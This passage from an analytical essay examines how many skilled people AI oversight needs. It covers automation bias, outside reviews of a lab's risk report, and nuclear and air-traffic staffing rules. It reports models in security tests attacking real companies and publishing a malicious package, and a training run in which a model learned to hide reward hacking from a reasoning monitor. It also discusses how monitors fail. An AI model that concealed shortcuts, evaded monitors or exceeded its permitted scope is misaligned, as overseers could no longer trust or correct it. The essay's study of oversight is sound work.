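The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Real reviewers miss some, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it properly.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most followed it, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

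Wrong suggestions from an AI system mislead experts too, though less often than novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% and 20% correctly. A lab that assigns reviews to its newest staff because its experts are busy may therefore get much less protection than it would from the same number of experts.

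People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the worked example, about one in a hundred of the first monitor's flags is real, and the second filter raises that to nearly half. The second filter could therefore make reviewers more attentive as well as save them time. None of these experiments involved people reviewing AI agents, so the size of the effect could be quite different at an AI lab.

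The best public data on how people treat agents' requests come from programmers. *Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the actions for which the agent asked permission. This rate alone is not enough to tell whether they were careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful one still approves 99.9%. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a company would have to include some that it knows are harmful.

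Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a sensible use of limited attention, but it only works while someone is watching, and interrupting doesn't help after the agent has taken an action that nobody can undo.

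### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A lab's staff may also misjudge how good its oversight is, and outsiders have had a few chances to check. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the report. The report's argument includes the claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known faults.

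Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

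Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, the case for low risk weakens as models improve and has to rely more on monitoring, which is the part METR had doubts about.

The review also had limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a March review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also drawn on its own tests of the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the later review or redacted passages. It redacted nothing, and METR said the company's comments had not changed the review's conclusions. Readers cannot judge the criticism of Anthropic's monitoring for themselves because the examples behind it remain private.

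METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review supports the general verdict on risk but does not settle the doubts about monitoring, which concern a different part of Anthropic's report.

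In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing labs because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, reviews like METR's are closer to expert opinion than to a financial audit, and their quality depends on a small number of experienced people.

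Some of the failures Anthropic disclosed were simpler. A gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A monitor cannot flag an action it never receives, however accurate it is and however many people review its flags.

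### Security tests with an open door

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that one wrong setting had undermined a set of its capture-the-flag security tests, in which a model tries to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines it used were connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew this.

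*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases that Anthropic found. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The package was available for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

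Anthropic began to review its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It started on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of runs with internet access. It found those runs in August while assembling records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

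Reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 working years. Five minutes is also far too short for the worst cases, because the model actively worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs behind the incidents. Claude made the search possible, but it was checking other Claude models, which could share its faults.

Understanding the incidents took far longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. After closer study, which included rerunning the models from midway through the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan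 Calvin, discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had by then written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and it later retreated from the letter. Dario Amodei accepted that this could have been handled better.

The misconfiguration was not the only problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

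Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitors on real failures. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three, and the classifiers for auto mode would have blocked two of them. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The model had wrongly reasoned that the environment was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to make the same mistake.

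Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and nothing in its July account suggests that either company had too few staff. Anthropic named several checks that might have helped, including testing every route to the internet before the exercises began and watching the logs live. The first check need not take many people, since someone might have found the fault in a minute by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment.

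### A training penalty in the wrong place

A single error in training can damage the information that monitors depend on. During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Developers call this reward hacking and may penalise it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so monitors may be able to spot shortcuts that appear there.

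*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the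 change.

Someone monitoring only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts over a period at the start of the run, and that this number grew by 26%, as the telltale features did. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. This estimate is rough because the features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts.

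The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so Google's mistake probably harmed no customer. Google cited it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It called the error accidental, but we cannot infer from that whether it had enough staff. At least one other lab has also put a model's reasoning under this kind of pressure. Mowshowitz's list of lapses in the Anthropic report includes exposing reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

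A few people who compared the reasoning with the finished solutions could have noticed that the two matched less and less. More reviewers would not have helped much if they had all read only the reasoning.

### The case for automated oversight

Despite these faults, automated oversight works far better than human review alone. To read all 10 million daily actions in the worked example, at five minutes each, a lab would need about 104,000 reviewers, roughly four times as many people as LinkedIn showed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Ten people reading actions at random would find a harmful one about once every 104 days. With the single monitor, the same ten people would see about nine harmful actions a day.

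Automated monitors also work at night, apply the same standard to the last flag as to the first, and can block an action within seconds. Anthropic could rescan old transcripts once it learned what to look for, which would have been impossible if the only record had been its reviewers' memories. The realistic question for a small staff is therefore how to tell when its monitors are failing.

The obvious method is for auditors to read a random sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag, as carefully as they read the flagged ones. This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. An auditor who reads 96 unflagged actions a day gets through about 24,000 in a working year. If none of those is harmful, the usual statistical rule (3 divided by the sample size) gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 8,000 unflagged actions are. With 10 million actions a day, the monitor could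 still be missing about 1,250 harmful ones every day. In the worked example it misses five, and a year of sampling could not distinguish five from 1,250.

Auditors can do much better if they concentrate on actions that could do lasting damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimated that only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. At the imaginary lab this would be 80,000 a day. If auditors checked a random sample of 24,000 of those and found none harmful, they could estimate that at most about ten a day were harmful. The lab can shrink the group further by restricting what agents can do. In its own use, Anthropic found that isolating Claude Code from most of the computer and network reduced permission requests by 84%. Tight limits on access give people less to check, provided someone verifies that the limits work.

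Planted test cases are better for measuring how often a monitor misses rare harms. Testers insert known harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 190 out of 200, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between 91% and 97%. Frequent tests would also expose a monitor that has stopped working, and might have shortened Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap. Airports test human screeners in the same way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Seeing targets more often should also help screeners stay alert.

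Testers can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real, and that had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests.

A separately built monitor can reveal some of what the planted cases leave out. Suppose one monitor finds 95 harmful actions and another finds 80, with 76 on both lists. The second monitor has found 80% of the first one's cases, so if the two fail independently, it has probably found about 80% of all harmful actions, which would put the total at about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. But if there were another 50 harmful actions that neither monitor could detect, the estimate would still be 100. The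 monitors should therefore use different models and different evidence. For example, one could read the agent's reasoning and the other only its actions. Anthropic's monitors did not all fail on the same incidents, which suggests that this variety helps.

A weaker model used as the second monitor understands less of what it reads, but it is less likely to share the aims of the model it checks. In *AI Control* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied how to use a strong model safely even if it were deliberately trying to insert hidden flaws into programs. Some of their methods use a weaker model, which developers have more reason to trust, to score how suspicious each program is, and people audit only the most suspicious ones. These methods caught more of the flaws than simpler methods did, but the programs were short and self-contained, unlike most of the software a lab runs.

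Staff still need expertise to invent realistic test cases and work out why two monitors disagree. People who have lost the skill to do the agents' work themselves would struggle with both. Having one expert design every test and monitor also creates a new single point of failure, since that person's mistaken assumptions would affect them all.

Auditors also need the authority to act on what they find. A lab could agree in advance that if a monitor catches fewer than 90% of planted cases, agents lose access to sensitive systems until someone fixes the monitor. With that rule, a junior auditor doesn't have to persuade an executive in the middle of a release. Anthropic showed that a lab can stop quickly when it halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. But pausing tests costs less than pausing a product with paying customers,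 and even a same-day decision would have been too slow for a malicious package that was online for only an hour. When harm spreads that fast, the monitor has to block the action first, and people can then decide whether to lift the block.

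## Outside overseers and rules on minimum staffing

A lab's own auditors work for the executives whose decisions they check. Government institutes and independent evaluators don't, but they are small and recruit from the same limited group of specialists as the labs.

### Three government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped outside overseer. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department that runs it. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly the institute's annual funding on computing and infrastructure every two days.

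The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's staff at roughly 100. That figure probably covers only technical staff, since the institute reported around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute cannot compel a lab to do anything, but it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model in April. It published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

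The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

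The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left in April 2026, within a week of taking the job, as 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) reports. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, then also became the center's acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

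On 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported that by November it had stopped, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration also planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political pressure could alter the center's findings, while supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring it money. Either way, losing three senior people would be a serious problem for such a small organisation.

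Only the European Union's AI Office has real power over the labs. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate companies that provide general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the two teams' combined 72.

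The Commission expects to offer about 40 more posts in 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes one-year contracts that managers can extend to six years in total. If all 40 people started in 2027 and stayed for the full term, the office would lose them all in 2033. It could avoid this by staggering the hiring or finding permanent posts for some of them.

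### Hiring from the same pool

The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The EU office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at leading labs can easily earn more than $1 million. Some British staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers for what they called a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for a whole career.

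The EU office also accepts only EU citizens, and it hires so slowly that candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. In September 2025 it still had no lead scientific adviser, nine months after applications closed. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, and a panel of 60 outside experts now supports its work, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

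Many overseers learned their skills at the companies they now examine. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Simon Möller left Google for the EU office. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI.

People move in the other direction too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American center, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year, Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the fees to charity. Overseers also recruit from one another, which leaves the total number of people checking AI unchanged. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the British institute to the EU office, and at least two EU staff went the opposite way in 2025. These individual cases don't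 show whether the labs gain or lose more people overall.

Experience at a lab helps an overseer. Someone who has run a safety test for a release knows which records exist, which results a company tends to leave out and how a deadline can shorten the work. But a former employee may still own shares, have close friends on the team under review or hope to return, and even an inspector with no ties to a lab may go easy on a possible future employer.

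Governments can reduce these conflicts by requiring overseers to sell their shares in AI companies, which removes one motive for leniency. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Few candidates would accept a rule that made them give up gains that large.

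Banning recent lab employees altogether would do more harm. A two-year ban would have kept Irving out of the institute when he left DeepMind. A better rule would bar new arrivals from reviewing their former employer for a year or two, make their financial interests public, and require inspectors to wait before joining a company they have recently examined. The waiting period would discourage some applicants, so it should be short and perhaps paid.

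### Independent evaluators move into the labs

METR and Apollo Research are smaller organisations with no legal power to enter a lab. They depend on companies for access, though they can refuse to endorse a test they consider inadequate. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some private information about their use, for its first Frontier Risk Report.

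In the past, outside testers usually received a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may also do harm inside the company months before release. Testing the model alone can't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

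Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and question staff. In September 2026 the leaders of several labs called for such evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. In October it began giving a METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will embed evaluators whatever its rivals do.

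On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord, and they may well do so, since the accord called for less than Altman had pledged.

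Evaluators who have access to a lab may still not be independent of it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each lab to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

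Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, so a critical report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. METR is in a better position because it has historically refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models.

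At first, embedding outside evaluators mostly moves existing experts into the labs. METR's earlier assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Keeping a team of that size at four labs all year would take ten people. METR could probably find ten, but they would have less time to design new tests or help governments. METR is also working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the checks on both.

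Still, the same ten evaluators can find more with better information. An evaluator outside the company might spend a week inferring from a model's behaviour what an engineer inside could confirm in five minutes. Evaluators who work beside engineers may also pick up tacit knowledge, which they can take to their next assignment if confidentiality rules allow.

Money could increase the number of evaluators over time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, more than four times the British institute's budget. The field will grow if they spend the money on training newcomers, but public overseers may end up weaker if they use it to hire experienced people at several times the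 government's pay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence on decisions.

### Minimum crews at nuclear plants

In some industries, regulators set the minimum number of experts a company must have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on site during every shift (10 CFR 50.54(m)). If the reactor is shut down but still contains fuel, the minimum is one of each. Two operating reactors that share a control room need at least two senior operators and three others.

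The rule also requires a senior operator in the control room and a second licensed person at the controls while a reactor is operating. Plants' own operating conditions typically let a crew fall below the minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided managers act at once to replace them.

A plant with one reactor needs roughly 20 licensed operators to keep four on every shift, so no single resignation can leave it without a crew. Covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and training are included.

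The commission also regulates skill. Operators must pass a written examination and an operating test, then take another operating test every year. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before taking a post alone. These rules directly address the loss of practice that Bainbridge described in automated plants.

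The safety benefit of the minimum number is hard to measure because every American reactor has to meet it, which leaves no comparison group. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suggests that having enough operators does not ensure safety. Four licensed operators were on duty at the damaged reactor, as many as the current rule requires for a plant with one reactor. They misread the signs of a stuck valve and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission found serious faults in their training and in the control room's design.

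### When air traffic controllers are short

Air traffic control is an essential service that has staffing targets but often misses them. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical facilities had less than 85% of the controllers they were supposed to have. The facility that directs aircraft approaching New York's airports had 54%. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a report from the Transportation Research Board, found that between 2013 and 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its staffing models called for.

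Managers can't quickly fix a shortage of air traffic controllers, because a new controller usually needs two to three years of training. Instead, they rely on overtime and slow traffic. In November 2025, when many controllers missed work during a government shutdown that had stopped their pay, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports. The cuts disrupted passengers' travel but matched the workload to the number of controllers available.

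Accident investigations give mixed evidence on understaffing. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, killing 71 people, while one controller in Zurich worked two stations and a colleague rested. Maintenance had also disabled part of the warning system and the main telephone lines. German investigators listed the air traffic control company's tolerance of single-person night shifts among the causes.

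In 2006 an airliner took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. One controller was on duty, although FAA guidance called for two. US accident investigators mainly blamed the pilots and said they could not determine whether a second controller would have made a difference.

Both cases are extreme, and nobody investigates the thousands of nights when one controller coped. Still, the two cases suggest that understaffing is most dangerous when something else has already failed. A single engineer on duty at a lab might handle every ordinary alarm but be overwhelmed if the monitoring software failed during an attack.

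### What AI rules require

No major rule on frontier AI requires a lab to employ a minimum number of qualified safety staff, name a successor for a key safety role, or prepare a handover plan.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on minimum staffing. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level. The board oversees these risks, specific executives manage them, someone outside the main business supports and monitors that work, and internal auditors check it. The company must give these people suitable resources, including staff.

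The code also describes who is qualified to evaluate models, such as people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, people who have developed a widely used test, and people with three years of practical work in the field. A company should normally bring in outside evaluators too, but it may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. A shortage of experts can therefore excuse a company from outside evaluation.

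The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these staffing provisions, and Meta did not sign at all.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance for carrying it out and the company's use of outside assessors. A company could satisfy the law without saying how many people do the work. But if it promised in its framework that two qualified people would always be on call, breaking that promise could lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

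METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' voluntary policies. All twelve contain some form of accountability, and nine set conditions for halting plans to release a model. Those conditions apply when dangerous abilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready, not when a company loses the people who run the safeguards. Minimum staffing and succession are not among the nine common elements METR identified.

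Under OpenAI's policy, members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about dangerous abilities, serve one-year terms, and the chief executive can reappoint them to keep experience in the group. Regular rotation could help with succession because it would produce former members who could step in. However, the chief executive also chooses who serves.

| Rule | Minimum number | Skill | Successor or handover plan |
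|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor rule | Four per shift for one operating reactor | Licence, yearly test and regular practice | No named successor, but every shift needs a full crew |
| EU code of practice | None | Example qualifications for evaluators | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None |
| Companies' own policies | Not a common element | Varies | Not a common element |

### Would a minimum help?

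A lab told to employ 20 safety engineers could comply by giving 20 existing programmers a new title, so a headcount rule does not guarantee skill. An AI regulator would also find it much harder than a nuclear regulator to write a licensing examination, because reactors of one type behave alike for decades, while the labs release new models every few weeks. A better test would be whether, without the usual experts, the people on duty can find a planted fault, withdraw a model's access and restore an earlier version.

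Minimums are also a greater burden on small companies. Keeping two qualified people on duty at all times takes about ten employees, which is 0.2% of Anthropic's staff but 20% of a 50-person start-up's. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by applying its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a better trigger than the number of employees, since a lab that had replaced most of its staff with AI might have few employees and still control an extremely capable model. Smaller developers could share an on-call team, though its members would have to know each company's systems.

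Automation could soon make any fixed staffing minimum obsolete. The nuclear industry faced this problem when NuScale designed a plant in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors. The old table of crew sizes made little sense for that design, and after simulator tests the commission accepted a plan for three licensed operators. AI rules could work similarly, with a default minimum that a lab may reduce if it demonstrates that fewer people can handle a serious failure, including one in which its own models are unavailable.

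The possibility of automation is also a reason to set a minimum staffing level. A lab saves money by cutting people whose skills it rarely needs, and it may not discover the mistake for years. Competition makes these cuts more tempting, and a rule that binds every large lab would remove the advantage of cutting first.

A strict minimum would have side effects in such a small field. Labs that had to hire more safety specialists quickly would probably take some from government institutes and evaluators. The rule could also give staff more leverage. If a lab needed five qualified people to operate legally and had only six, any two of them could shut it down by resigning. Some would welcome that as a check on executives, but a competitor would also have a reason to hire those two.

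A modest rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require each large lab to name a deputy for every role that is essential to stopping or repairing a model, have the deputy do the job for a week each year, and tell the regulator within days if both the deputy and the person in the role leave. Until the lab filled the gap, it would have to run fewer agents or restrict what they could do, as the FAA cut flights. A lab could comply mostly by training people it already employs. The regulator would need enough experts of its own to judge whether a deputy could really do the job.
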